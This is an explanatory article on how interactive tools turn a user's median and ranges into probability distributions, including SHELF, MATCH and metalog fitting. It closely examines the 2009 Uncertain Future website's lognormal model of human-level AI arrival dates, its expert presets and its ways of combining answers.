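# Interactive tools for stating and combining probability distributions about AI and the long-term future

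## What a median and a range say about a belief

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) or the long-term future rarely have enough data to compute an answer, so they rely on opinions they are unsure of. Interactive tools turn these opinions into probability curves. A user enters a best guess and a range, for example for the year in which machines will match human intelligence, and the software draws a curve from those numbers. Some tools then combine several curves into one forecast. The Uncertain Future, a 2009 website, is an early example of these interactive tools. Later ones include the forecasting platform Metaculus, the spreadsheet-like program Guesstimate and the simulation behind the scenario AI 2027.

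All of these tools turn two or three numbers, a best guess and a range, into a probability curve that covers every possible value. The programmer has to choose a rule for filling in the curve between and beyond those numbers. Visitors hardly see this step, but different rules can produce very different forecasts from the same answers.

### Probability as a degree of belief

The one-in-six probability of rolling a given number on a die describes how often that number comes up over many throws. Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, so the tools instead treat probability as the strength of one person's belief. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, traces this theory back at least to Frank Ramsey in 1926, with later contributions by Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage.

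Someone who thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 30% should be equally happy with a prize if it rains or the same prize if she draws a red ball from an urn where 30 of the 100 balls are red. A neighbour who has seen the weather radar may say 80%. Their probabilities differ because they have different information, and neither has made an arithmetical mistake.

### The basic terms

A commuter is unsure how long tomorrow's train journey will last. She gives a 20% probability to 30–40 minutes, 40% to 40–50 minutes, 25% to 50–60 minutes and 15% to 60–90 minutes, and spreads the probability evenly within each band. This assignment of probability to every possible value is her *distribution*.

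*Density* is probability per unit of the quantity. Her density is 4 percentage points per minute between 40 and 50 minutes, and half a point per minute between 60 and 90. The hump-shaped curve that most tools draw shows density, so probability is the area under the curve, not its height.

The *cumulative curve* gives, for each value, the probability that the quantity is at or below it. The commuter's curve is at 20% at 40 minutes, 60% at 50, 85% at 60 and 100% at 90. A *quantile* is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, and it can be found by reading the same curve from probability to value. Her 5th percentile is 32.5 minutes, because the first quarter of the first band holds 5% of the probability, and her 95th percentile is 80 minutes. The range between these is her *90% interval*. Many tools call it a confidence interval, a term statisticians otherwise reserve for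 a range calculated from sampled data.

Her *median*, the 50th percentile, is 47.5 minutes, so she thinks the journey is equally likely to take more or less time than that. Her *mean*, the average of all values weighted by their probability, is 50 minutes. It is higher than the median because the journey can run much longer than usual but not much shorter. The gap is small for the train but can be very large for forecasts about AI.

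*Calibration* is agreement between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. If the commuter states a 90% interval every morning and about 90 of the next 100 journeys fall inside, she is well calibrated. People often state ranges that are too narrow for what they know, which psychologists call overprecision. A single forecast cannot show overprecision, because one journey either falls inside the range or does not.

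*Monte Carlo simulation* combines uncertain quantities. Suppose the commuter also has a distribution for her walk from the station. A computer draws one random ride time and one random walking time, adds them, and repeats this 10,000 times. The totals approximate the distribution of her whole trip time, and the 500th smallest is roughly its 5th percentile. This simple version treats the two times as independent, meaning that learning about one would not change her belief about the other. That assumption may well be wrong here, because snow would slow both the train and the walk.

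### Two numbers and a bell curve

The *normal distribution*, the symmetrical bell curve, has two parameters: the mean, and the standard deviation, which measures spread. Its 95th percentile always lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and its 5th percentile lies the same distance below. If a user states a 5th percentile *a* and a 95th percentile *b*, then:

a = mean − 1.645 × standard deviation

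b = mean + 1.645 × standard deviation

Adding the two equations gives the mean, and subtracting them gives the standard deviation:

mean = (a + b) / 2

standard deviation = (b − a) / 3.29

For an 80% interval the divisor is 2.56, because the 10th and 90th percentiles lie closer to the centre.

A quantity has a *lognormal distribution* if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. The conversion is therefore the same, with ln *a* and ln *b* in place of *a* and *b*:

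μ = (ln a + ln b) / 2

σ = (ln b − ln a) / 3.29

On the ordinary scale, the median is e^μ, which equals √(ab), the geometric mean of the two ends. The mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). The curve is skewed, with a long upper tail, and assigns no probability to values below zero.

Suppose a user gives 5 to 500 years as a 90% interval for the time until some technology arrives. The normal distribution that matches this interval has a mean and median of 252.5 years and a standard deviation of about 150. It also puts 4.7% of its probability below zero, which would mean that the technology has already arrived. The matching lognormal has σ = 1.40, a median of 50 years and a mean of about 133. The choice between the two distributions, which the user may not know anyone has made, therefore changes the median by about two centuries. It also changes the probability of a wait of more than 1,000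 years, from about one in three million under the normal to 1.6% under the lognormal.

The answer "5 to 500" is consistent with either a normal or a lognormal distribution. The lognormal suits someone who thinks in ratios, for whom the step from 5 to 50 is as large as the step from 50 to 500. It is usually the better guess for a positive quantity whose range spans a factor of a hundred, if only because it assigns no probability to negative numbers of years.

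Its mean, however, depends heavily on how much probability the range was meant to cover. If the user meant an 80% interval, σ rises to 1.80. The median stays at 50 years, but the mean nearly doubles to about 251. (It is close to the mean of the normal only by coincidence.) The increase comes from a small chance of very long waits, so a tool that reports means will be far more sensitive to the label on the input box than a tool that reports medians.

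Some evidence suggests that people do not distinguish precisely between the percentages attached to a range. O'Hagan asked participants in a training course to imagine a taxi ride to Heathrow airport that takes 33 minutes in usual traffic. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident the ride would not exceed, and others first gave a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups' first answers averaged about 90 minutes. O'Hagan notes that this is a single small sample, but his explanation is plausible. He suggests that people give a range that seems very likely to contain the true value, whatever percentage is specified.

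### Three numbers and two parameters

Many tools and surveys ask for a median as well as a range. Someone might give an event a 5% chance of happening within 5 years, a 50% chance within 10, and a 95% chance within 100. This is a reasonable belief for someone who thinks the event will probably come soon but may take very long if the current approach fails.

No normal distribution has these three percentiles, since its median would have to be the midpoint, 52.5 years. An ordinary lognormal does not fit either, since its median would have to be √(5 × 100), or 22.4 years. The distance from 5 to 10 years implies σ = 0.42 and the distance from 10 to 100 implies σ = 1.40, but a lognormal has only one σ. A family with two parameters can match three percentiles only by coincidence.

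One repair is to keep the median and change the ends. *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, Vivarium Research's guide for health modellers, includes code that builds a lognormal from the stated median and the ratio of the upper end to the lower. The guide recommends this when the median differs from the geometric mean of the ends only by rounding error. For a median of 10 years and a range of 5 to 100 years, the method gives a 90% interval of 2.2 to 44.7 years, which leaves out more than half of the stated range.

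Another repair adds a third parameter by letting the lognormal start somewhere other than zero. If *c* is the new starting point, the three percentiles fit when

(10 − c)² = (5 − c)(100 − c)

which gives c = 400/85, or about 4.7 years. The curve now passes through all three points exactly. But it does so by declaring the event impossible for the first 4.7 years and then packing the whole 5% into the next three and a half months. Hardly anyone who says "5% within five years" means that.

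O'Hagan
led a 2014 workshop for a UK Department of Health project that produced a shift of this kind. Five experts judged how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. Their final curve was a lognormal starting at −2, so it gave zero probability to a fall of more than 2%. O'Hagan pointed this out, and the experts decided that they could ignore the possibility, but people using a website may have nobody to point it out to them.

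### Least squares in SHELF and MATCH

Statisticians who interview experts have dealt with this problem for decades. They call the process of getting a person to express an uncertain belief as numbers *elicitation*. Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which is a package of documents, templates and software for elicitation. It is still in use, and version 1.13.0 of the software came out in April (Oakley 2026, *SHELF*). MATCH is a free web page that runs an earlier version of the same code (Morris, Oakley and Crowe 2013, *A web-based tool for eliciting probability distributions from experts*).

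In SHELF, the expert first writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, far enough apart that she would suspect an error if told the true value lay outside them. Starting with the extremes is meant to keep her from clinging to a best guess. She then gives her median, followed by her quartiles (the 25th and 75th percentiles). Experts aren't asked for the 5th and 95th percentiles in either SHELF or MATCH. Morris and colleagues avoid them because it is hard to judge tail values without being overconfident.

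The software then looks for the curve that comes closest to the answers. For a family with cumulative curve F, it picks the parameters that minimise

(F(Q1) − 0.25)² + (F(M) − 0.5)² + (F(Q3) − 0.75)²

where Q1, M and Q3 are the stated quartiles and median. This is a *least-squares* fit. It always returns something, but the curve may miss every one of the stated points, as SDG's *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions* notes of curve fitting in general. MATCH offers six families, among them the normal, the lognormal and the beta, which stays within two fixed limits. It also includes Student-t distributions, which resemble the normal but have heavier tails.

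The price of asking only about the middle is that the choice of family settles the tails. *SHELF overview*, the package's introductory guide, works through an example in which two experts estimate a candidate's share of the vote and agree on quartiles of 25% and 40% with a median of 30%. With limits of 0 and 100, the software returns these values, among others:

| Family | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
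|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12.5 | 50.4 |
| Skew-normal | 20.0 | 53.5 |
| Lognormal | 17.3 | 55.3 |
| Log Student-t | 14.8 | 64.1 |
| Beta | 15.2 | 51.2 |
| Mirrored log Student-t | 2.1 | 52.1 |
| Straight lines between points | 5.0 | 88.0 |

The smooth curves differ from one another by less than three percentage points at the three stated values, but their 5th percentiles differ by a factor of almost ten. Choosing the "best" fit automatically does not help much, because the criterion does not take the tails into account. In *Tools to Support the Sheffield Elicitation Framework* (2024), Oakley adds that with three judgements the skew-normal is likely to be chosen, because it has three parameters.

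Least squares is riskier still when the answers lie in the tails. For 5, 10 and 100 years, the best ordinary lognormal under this rule passes through 5 and 10 and is barely affected by 100. Its 95th percentile is 20 years, and it gives a wait of more than a century a probability of about two in a hundred million, although the user had said 5%. The sum of squares counts that as a miss of only five percentage points, whereas bending the curve towards 100 would cause larger misses at 5 and 10. SHELF's preference for quartiles and tertiles (the values that cut the probability into three equal parts) makes this kind of error less likely.

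### Straight lines and flexible families

A tool can also match every stated point by drawing straight lines between them on the cumulative curve, which spreads probability evenly within each segment, as in the commuter's bands. The difficulty is then at the two ends, where the user must supply limits beyond which the probability is zero. In the vote example, the top quarter of the probability is spread evenly from 40 to 100, which puts the 95th percentile at 88.

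With 5, 10 and 100 years, the lower limit is naturally zero, but the upper limit is arbitrary. The mean is about 36 years if the user sets the upper limit at 200 years, and about 56 if she sets it at 1,000. She may have entered that limit only to set the width of the graph.

The *metalog*, which Tom Keelin published in 2016, is a family of smooth curves for exactly this kind of input. In the modelling program of the same name, according to Analytica's *Keelin (MetaLog) distribution*, a user can specify one directly from a list of values and percentiles. Its three-term form gives the value at cumulative probability p as

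value(p) = a₁ + a₂ ln(p / (1 − p)) + a₃ (p − 0.5) ln(p / (1 − p))

Three points give three linear equations for the three coefficients, so no search is needed. More points allow more terms. According to SAS's *What is the metalog distribution?*, the model is smooth with three to six terms and can show several peaks with about seven or more.

The formula is flexible, but it can produce an invalid distribution. For 5, 10 and 100 years, the coefficients are 10, 16.1 and 32.1, and the formula gives 5 years at the 5th percentile but 2.7 years at the 10th. This is invalid because values cannot fall as the percentile rises. Applying the same formula to the logarithms of the three values gives a valid distribution and rules out negative years. Christopher Hadlock and Eric Bickel built another family of distributions that passes through any symmetric set of three percentiles, such as the 10th, 50th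 and 90th, but it also requires the user to state the bounds.

The following table gives the 99th percentile, in years, that each method derives from the same three answers.

| Method | 5th | 50th | 95th | 99th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, least squares | 5 | 10 | 20 | 27 |
| Lognormal from median and ratio | 2.2 | 10 | 45 | 83 |
| Lognormal with shifted zero | 5 | 10 | 100 | 320 |
| Straight lines, upper limit 200 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 180 |
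| Straight lines, upper limit 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 820 |
| Metalog on logarithms | 5 | 10 | 100 | 407 |

Even the four curves that respect all three answers range from 180 to 820 years. This spread strongly affects an average, or any calculation in which rare, extreme values dominate, but hardly affects the answer to a question such as "how likely is it within ten years?"

### Chips in bins

The *roulette* method uses chips instead of percentiles. It divides the range of the quantity into equal bins, and the expert places chips in them until their distribution reflects her belief. *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment* describes a version with 20 chips, each worth 5% of the probability, so putting six chips in the bin for the 2030s gives that decade 30%. Both SHELF and MATCH offer the method, and Morris and colleagues found that users tend to consider it the easiest.

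O'Hagan is less keen on having experts place chips in bins, because they are tempted to arrange the chips in a pleasing shape instead of thinking about the probabilities, and they tend to spread chips over whatever bins they see. He asked course participants to distribute probability over China's medal total at the next Summer Olympics. The lowest category, "less than 60", received 7.7% on average, but where he had split it into "50 to 59" and "less than 50", the two together received 10.4%. The sample was small, and he regards it only as supportive. If the effect is real, people will put more probability on late dates when a grid has a separate bin for every decade after 2060 than when it has one bin marked "after 2060".

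The coarseness of the chips also leaves the tails unclear. With 20 chips, nobody can express a probability between zero and 5%, and an empty bin may mean "impossible" or "less than one chip". SHELF's software handles this in two ways. In its main app, as Oakley explains in *Elicit judgements and fit distributions interactively*, an empty bin does not count as zero, and the fitting spreads some probability into it from neighbouring bins. A user who wants a true zero has to set limits and choose a distribution family that obeys them. A more specialised function in the same package, for differences between medical studies, has the opposite default. If the last filled bin runs from 70 to 80 and holds one chip of 20, the function treats values above 80 as impossible. If the user ticks an option, it instead uses the weaker statement that 5% lies above 70, and the fitted curve determines how far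 that 5% extends.

In an interview, the remedy for the problems with all these methods is feedback. The facilitator reads back percentiles of the fitted curve that the expert never gave, such as the 5th and 95th, and asks whether she accepts them. Morris and colleagues describe an expert who finds the resulting interval a little narrow and revises her quartiles. Someone using a forecasting website alone can make the same check only if the site displays those percentiles and she thinks to look at them.

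## How The Uncertain Future turned clicks into distributions

Visitors to The Uncertain Future answered questions about computing, neuroscience and global catastrophes, and the site calculated the probability of human-level AI for each year up to 2070. It was a project of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Work began in early 2008 with the institute's funding, according to *The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011). The institute's *Uncertain Future*, a short file that accompanies the code, lists seven people as having done most of the work: Steve Rayhawk, Anna Salamon, Thomas McCabe, Michael Anissimov, Rolf Nelson, Bryan Bishop and Michael Blume. The first five described the tool at a philosophy and computing conference in July 2009, and the institute announced its release that December.

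Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, gave the tool two purposes, projection and education. For projection, the developers would fix the structure of a model, choose its settings from experts' opinions, and compute how likely various futures were. For education, visitors could replace the experts' beliefs with their own and see what followed, which the developers called "the Socratic method meets modern probabilistic reasoning".

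### Why distributions and not storylines

Most writing about the future of AI tells one story. The Uncertain Future's opening page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, argues that a specific story works well only for someone who knows exactly what will happen. Rayhawk and colleagues add that AI depends on so many variables that a forecaster would need a great many scenarios to cover the plausible outcomes, while the best-known futurists concentrate on one. They also argue that people, including experts, put too much confidence in scenarios they can easily picture. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had at least published ranges of dates, but he did not say how probable they were.

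If a forecaster's main storyline has five steps, each 70% likely given the earlier ones, the whole storyline is only 17% likely. Someone who enters a distribution for every step also sees the outcomes that make up the other 83%. Rayhawk and colleagues write that for many users, the main storyline turned out to hold only a minority of their total probability. They report no experiment on whether these users became better forecasters.

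The developers expected some visitors to refuse to give numbers for technologies that do not exist. In The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they reply that nobody has data on space colonies, yet everyone thinks humans are more likely to settle Mars than Neptune, so people must have some information to go on. They also reassure the visitor who says 5% and later learns that the right answer was one in a million, since a person who says 5% already expects the event not to happen 19 times out of 20. Someone who says one in a million and means it should almost never have to move up to 5%.

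### What the visitor saw

The questionnaire had four parts: whether human-level AI is possible in principle, how long it would take under business as usual, what a catastrophe would change, and what would change if brain-enhancing methods sped up research. Most questions came with a graph, and the visitor answered by dragging a curve across it or typing numbers into boxes. One early user described green and red lines that marked the ends of a 90% range. This user widened the range until it covered the ranges of nearly all the experts included.

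A list of expert claims appeared beside the graph. Each claim had a quotation or summary, a line headed "Implication" where the developers said what followed from it, a reference, and usually a button that moved the visitor's curve to the developers' version of that expert's belief. A caption described this version as "our interpretation". Rayhawk and colleagues imagine a user, Bob, who knows little about nuclear war. He can defer to the experts on that question and save his effort for questions he knows something about. The developers warned visitors that people who start from a displayed value tend to adjust it too little.

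### Two numbers on a logarithmic scale

For most questions, the site stored the two parameters of a lognormal distribution, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the logarithm. For a quantity such as the computing power needed to simulate a brain, the developers took the logarithm of the quantity itself. For dates, they took the logarithm of the number of years since 1950, because counting from year zero would be useless. They chose 1950 because serious AI work began around then, as they explain in *A5 Math*, one of the site's mathematical notes.

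The question about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the computing power that a dollar buys, asked when the doubling would level off. Each expert button supplied a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. In every preset, the 5th and 95th percentiles were equally far from the 50th, so the three numbers held no more information than a mean and a standard deviation.

One of the developers' reasons for using lognormals was that the curve has a single hump and falls away on both sides, "but not too quickly". The log Student-t curves in SHELF also have this shape, and they fall away even more slowly.

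They also argued that visitors' uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. This is clearly true for the brain's computing power, where the expert estimates on the site ranged from about 10¹⁴ to about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The argument doesn't apply to dates, because the model ran from 2010 to 2070, which is 60 to 120 years after 1950, a factor of two.

A further argument comes from the central limit theorem. Adding many independent random terms gives roughly a normal distribution, so multiplying many independent positive factors gives roughly a lognormal one. This again suits computing power, which one might estimate as neurons times synapses per neuron times operations per synapse. A date is harder to see as a product. If research goes through successive stages, their durations add. If a forecaster instead divides the remaining research by the research done per year, her errors multiply,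 but they affect only the time after 2009, not the 59 years since 1950 that had already passed.

The last argument is based on the observation that many real data sets are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. If someone starts with such an even spread and then gets a rough measurement of the logarithm with a normal error, the result is a lognormal distribution. The mathematics is correct, but for dates the result depends on the year from which we count. If we count from 1950, an even spread on the logarithmic scale makes arrival between 2010 and 2070 as likely as arrival between 2070 and 2190.

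The lognormal's starting year also affects its median. A visitor in 2009 might have given a 90% interval of 2020 to 2100 for some technology. Measured from 1950, the ends are 70 and 150 years, so the median is √(70 × 150), or about 102 years, which gives 2052. Measured from 2009, the ends are 11 and 91 years, and the median is 2041. Starting from the present would also have kept all the probability in the future.

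### Skewness and free-form curves

Some visitors wanted a skewed curve, or one they could draw point by point. The developers refused, partly because the model had to stay tractable: "the world doesn't fit into a web app". Lognormals make some of the calculations very easy. For example, the model divided the computing power that brain-like AI needs by the money available for it. When both quantities are lognormal and independent, their ratio is also lognormal, and its parameters can be found by subtracting the means of their logarithms and adding the variances. A Monte Carlo simulation would have worked with curves of any shape, but with some random noise in the output.

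They also thought that more parameters would add little realism, and that the mean had an intuitive meaning as the best guess and the standard deviation as the uncertainty around it. The second claim is doubtful when they are the mean and standard deviation of a logarithm. One expert button loads a mean of 2.30 and a standard deviation of 0.2 (in base-10 logarithms). The resulting curve peaks in 2111, with a median near 2150 and a mean in 2172, and a visitor could reasonably call any of these dates her best guess.

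More parameters would add realism only for some beliefs. If a visitor thinks AI will come around 2029, give or take a decade, a lognormal counted from 1950 is almost symmetrical, and a skewness setting would hardly matter. But another visitor may think that current methods will either succeed within 20 years or fail for a century. Her distribution has two humps, and the site could only turn it into one broad hump whose peak might fall in the decades she considers unlikely. A free-form curve would have let her draw both humps, but she would have had to choose where it ends.

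### The probability that fell before 2010

A curve that starts in 1950 can put some of its probability in years when everyone knows that human-level AI did not appear. The developers' second mathematical note, *A6 Math*, contains the formula for AI that does not copy the brain. The density in year t is

f(t) = 1 / (σ √(2π) (t − 1950)) × exp(−(ln(t − 1950) − μ)² / 2σ²)

and the cumulative probability is the area under this density from 2010, not from 1950, up to year t.

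The formula drops the probability before 2010 without rescaling the rest to add up to 100%. A person who learned that the event had not happened yet would rescale it. The missing share becomes, in effect, a probability that this kind of AI never arrives, although the visitor did not enter that probability.

The more uncertain she is, the more probability the formula discards. With a median of 2050, it discards 1.3% at a standard deviation of 0.1, 13% at 0.2, and 23% at 0.3. This works against the developers' advice to correct for overconfidence by widening the curve. Widening it from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the stated probability of AI by 2033 from 21% to 16%, because so much of the added uncertainty falls before 2010.

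The program itself may have behaved differently. For instance, the formula contains a natural logarithm, but the values behind the expert buttons make sense only in base 10.

### Decoding the expert buttons

The institute released the code in 2011, and a public copy last changed in April 2012, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Uncertain Future*. The site ran as a Java applet, a small program inside the web page, and browsers were already dropping support for applets. *Instructions for running The Uncertain Future* (riceissa, 2020) showed how to start the applet outside the browser on Linux. The expert buttons no longer worked there, but riceissa noted that users could still find their values in the source code of the help pages.

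The mean for each date button is the base-10 logarithm of a number of years after 1950. The "Kurzweil" button, on the question of when neuroscience will understand the brain well enough, has a mean of 1.8976. Ten to that power is 79, which gives 2029, the date Kurzweil predicted. If the mean were a natural logarithm, it would give 6.7 years, or a date in 1956. The first six rows below concern AI that does not copy the brain, and the last four concern sufficient understanding of the brain.

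| Button | Claim beside it | Mean, standard deviation | Median | 90% interval | Share before 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstadter | "a very very long ways to go" | 2.17, 0.1 | 2098 | 2051–2166 | under 0.1% |
| McCarthy | Maybe 5 years, maybe 500 | 2.30, 0.2 | 2150 | 2044–2376 | 0.5% |
| Moravec (robots) | Fully intelligent robots before 2050 | 1.954, 0.05 | 2040 | 2024–2059 | under 0.1% |
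| Moravec (hardware) | Supercomputers already match the brain | 1.845, 0.05 | 2020 | 2008–2035 | 9% |
| Bostrom | Under 50% by 2033 | 2.0, 0.2 | 2050 | 1997–2163 | 13% |
| Hawkins | Will come before brain-copying AI | 2.0, 0.1 | 2050 | 2018–2096 | 1.3% |
| Horgan | Software cannot encode the brain | 2.5, 0.08 | 2266 | 2184–2378 | under 0.1% |
| Markram | Whole-brain model within ten years of 2008 | 1.832, 0.08 | 2018 | 2000–2042 | 25% |
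| Modha | Simulation of half a mouse brain | 1.903, 0.04 | 2030 | 2019–2043 | 0.1% |
| Kurzweil | Accurate brain simulations by 2029 | 1.8976, 0.04 | 2029 | 2018–2042 | 0.1% |

Of the experts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom came closest to giving a probability. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century, but put the probability by 2033 below 50%. The full lognormal behind his button is consistent with that, giving 34% by 2033. After the formula drops the years before 2010, the figure falls to 21% and the median moves from 2050 to 2067. Proper rescaling would have given 24% and a median of 2058.

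However, many other curves also fit Bostrom's sentence, which only requires the cumulative probability to be below 50% at 2033. Any lognormal with a median after 2033 meets that condition, whether the median is 2034 or 2500 and whatever the spread. The developers supplied the 2050 and the 0.2. Bostrom was also writing about superintelligence, while the question was about human-level AI. Human-level AI would presumably come first, so someone could agree with him and still give human-level AI more than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033.

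John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, said in 2002 that the necessary conceptual advances might take five years or 500, though he doubted that they would take as long as 500. If those numbers are the ends of a 90% interval counted from 2002, the lognormal has a median wait of 50 years, which puts the median arrival in 2052. The median behind his button is about a century later. The button's curve gives a 0.3% probability to arrival by 2007, and about half of that falls before 2002, when he spoke. McCarthy attached no percentages to his numbers, so nobody can say that 0.3% is wrong, but it is a strange way to represent a five-year wait that he said was possible.

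### What two parameters leave out

Several of the claims contain no date. Jeff Hawkins, who wrote a book on how the brain produces intelligence, expected AI built on the brain's general principles to come before AI that copies the brain in detail. The button turned this claim about order into a median of 2050, and the visitor's other answers could then easily put brain-copying AI first. The model treated the two arrival dates as independent, so the visitor had no way to enter what Hawkins believed.

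The developers concluded from the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power that the supercomputers of 2008 would be fast enough "if we had the necessary knowledge". The question is how soon that knowledge will come, and the button supplied 2020. "Modha" stands for a team at IBM and the University of Nevada that ran a crude simulation of half a mouse brain at a tenth of normal speed. The developers took this to mean that a human brain might follow "within a few decades or less", and gave the forecast a 90% interval only 24 years wide.

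A claim that something will never happen fits even less well. The science journalist John Horgan reported that the neurobiologist Steven Rose rejected the idea of encoding the brain's software in a computer. A lognormal can't assign any probability to "never", so the developers picked a date around 2266. Rose's objection fit better under the site's opening question, which asked whether AI is possible in principle. Replacing "never" with 2266 makes little difference to a model that stops in 2070, since both imply almost no chance before then. But the curve puts the probability of sufficient knowledge of the brain by 2070 at about one in 14 million. That is far more certainty than a reported opinion can support, and the developers warned visitors against this kind of certainty.

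The Uncertain Future treated deadlines as medians. In 2008, Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain simulation project, thought he could model a complete human brain in "ten years or less". He presumably thought success by 2018 was more likely than not. But his button put the median at 2018, so half of the probability came later, and a quarter lay before 2010.

The Moore's law presets seem to have the same problem with open-ended claims. The developers wrote that Kurzweil's argument implied exponentially falling hardware costs "for at least a century". The mathematical notes suggest that the numbers behind his button are powers of ten of computing power per dollar, not years. If so, his median limit is 4.4 powers of ten above the one for Pat Gelsinger, an Intel executive who expected the trend to last through 2029. At one doubling every 18 months, hardware would reach Kurzweil's limit 22 years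 after Gelsinger's.

The developers had the most freedom in choosing the spreads, because hardly any of the experts had stated one. For the date of sufficient brain knowledge, they gave Kurzweil a 90% interval of about 12 years either side of 2029. He had estimated that matching the brain takes between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations a second, but the upper end of the developers' 90% interval for computing power is about 2,000 times the lower end, which leaves only 38% of the probability inside his own range. Both intervals may be sensible guesses about how wrong Kurzweil could be, but the first is narrow and the second very wide, and the developers chose both widths themselves.

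The developers printed the quotation next to each button, so a careful visitor could compare it with the curve and move the curve. The tool also contained errors that a visitor could not have detected from the curve, such as a caption that attributed Moravec's prediction about robots to McCarthy. A rough preset does limited harm when the tool is used for education, because the visitor is meant to replace it. It matters more when the tool is used for projection, because the experts' opinions set the model's parameters and the developers' reading of a quotation becomes part of the forecast.

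## How The Uncertain Future combined the answers

The Uncertain Future calculated the overall probability of human-level AI from visitors' answers to questions about hardware, neuroscience, catastrophes and other parts of the problem. Visitors never estimated the overall probability directly. The site combined their answers mostly by multiplying probabilities, which is correct only if the answers are independent, and the developers knew that the answers often were not.

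### Brain-like AI

The developers used the word "neuromorphic" for AI that copies the structure of the brain in software. In their model, such AI exists in a given year if human-level AI is possible in principle, the best-funded project can afford enough hardware, and neuroscientists know enough about the brain. *A5 Math* multiplies the three probabilities:

P(brain-like AI in year t) = P(possible) × P(enough hardware in t) × P(enough knowledge in t)

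The visitor entered the first probability directly, and it was the same for every year. The third came from the lognormal distribution she had set for the date of sufficient brain knowledge. For the hardware, the site compared three quantities: the computing power a dollar buys, the money available to the best-funded project, and the computing power that brain-like AI needs. The project has enough hardware if

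computing power per dollar > computing power needed / money available

The right-hand side is an efficiency threshold. It is lognormal because it is the ratio of two independent lognormal quantities, and dividing them subtracts their normally distributed logarithms.

For example, a visitor might think that brain-like AI needs 10¹⁷ operations a second, with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten, and that the best-funded project has $100 million, with a standard deviation of 0.5 powers of ten. The median threshold is then 10¹⁷ / 10⁸, or 10⁹ operations a second per dollar, and its standard deviation is √(1.5² + 0.5²), or 1.58 powers of ten. Suppose a dollar in 2030 buys 10¹⁰ operations a second, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. The median hardware is then one power of ten better than the median threshold, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of √(1.58² + 1²), or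 1.87 powers of ten. If the gap is normally distributed, it is above zero, meaning the hardware suffices, with a probability of 0.7.

The actual calculation was a little harder, because computing power per dollar depended on when Moore's law would end. The visitor gave a normal distribution for that year. Since hardware improves exponentially until then, this becomes a lognormal distribution over the final level of efficiency. At one doubling every 18 months, ten years of uncertainty about the end of Moore's law means a factor of about 100 in the final level. In the model, progress slowed gradually as it approached this limit, so the distribution of efficiency in the years before the limit was not a simple lognormal.

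The developers treated the money available as one unknown number that stays the same every year. The best-funded project of 2060 therefore has the same budget as the best-funded project of 2010, and it can buy more computing only if computing is cheaper.

If the visitor gives 0.9 to AI being possible and 0.5 to sufficient brain knowledge by 2030, the probability of brain-like AI in 2030 is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 31.5%.

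### Other kinds of AI

The visitor gave a date for AI that does not copy the brain in a single answer. *A6 Math* then combines the two routes by adding their probabilities and subtracting the overlap:

P(any AI) = P(brain-like) + P(other) − P(brain-like) × P(other)

If the other kind of AI has a 20% probability by 2030, the result is 31.5% + 20% − 6.3%, or 45.2%.

This formula uses the answer to the site's opening question, whether human-level AI is possible at all, only for the brain-like route. A visitor who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is impossible should never see more than 90% for AI of any kind. But if her answers imply 70% for brain-like AI by 2070 and 80% for the other kind, the formula gives 94%. Even if she allowed for impossibility in both answers, the formula treats it as two separate obstacles, so it could block one route and not the other. Treating it as a single obstacle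 that blocks both routes gives 88%.

### Catastrophes

For nuclear war, the visitor entered a typical yearly rate for 2010 and another for 2070, each with a spread, and the site interpolated between them. The spread represented what the developers called the world's "disaster-proneness". According to *A8 Math*, this is a single number from a standard normal distribution that does not change over time, so a world that is unexpectedly prone to nuclear war in 2010 is still unexpectedly prone to it in 2070. For each level of disaster-proneness, the probability of a war by a given year is

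1 − exp(−sum of the yearly rates up to that year)

and the site averaged this over all levels.

Suppose the typical rate is 0.5% a year throughout, and each standard deviation of disaster-proneness multiplies it by three. The probability of nuclear war between 2010 and 2030 is then 9.5% in a typical world, 26% in a world one standard deviation more disaster-prone, and 3% in a world one standard deviation less so. The average over all worlds is about 15%, rising to 33% by 2070. The model draws disaster-proneness once for the whole period, which concentrates the wars in the more disaster-prone worlds. If it drew a new level every year, any world could have dangerous years, and the figure for 2070 would be 42%.

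The developers therefore modeled dependence where they thought it mattered, between different years for the same risk, but not between different risks. The site ran the same calculation for other disasters, using a separate disaster-proneness, and combined the result with nuclear war using the same formula as for the two kinds of AI. With a 15% chance of nuclear war and a 5% chance of any other disaster, the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 is about 19%.

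### Faster research

The visitor could also say how much intelligence enhancement would speed up science. The site measured this in research-years, "as though time were running faster", according to a help page. If enhanced scientists do ten extra years' worth of work by 2050, the probability of AI in 2050 becomes the one the visitor originally gave for 2060.

*A9 Math* considers two ways of getting better scientists. One is iterated embryo selection, a technique nobody had developed, which would repeatedly select embryos and breed from their cells in the laboratory. The other is everything else that might make researchers more effective, which enters as a single multiplier. The number of research-years in a calendar year is

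multiplier × (100,000 + extra researcher-equivalents from embryo selection) / 100,000

where 100,000 is the assumed number of ordinary researchers. If 1,000 future researchers were conceived through embryo selection in every year from 2021 to 2040, and each did the work of five ordinary scientists, they would add 100,000 researcher-equivalents by 2060 and double the speed of research. They would contribute nothing before 2041, because the developers assumed that people start research at 20.

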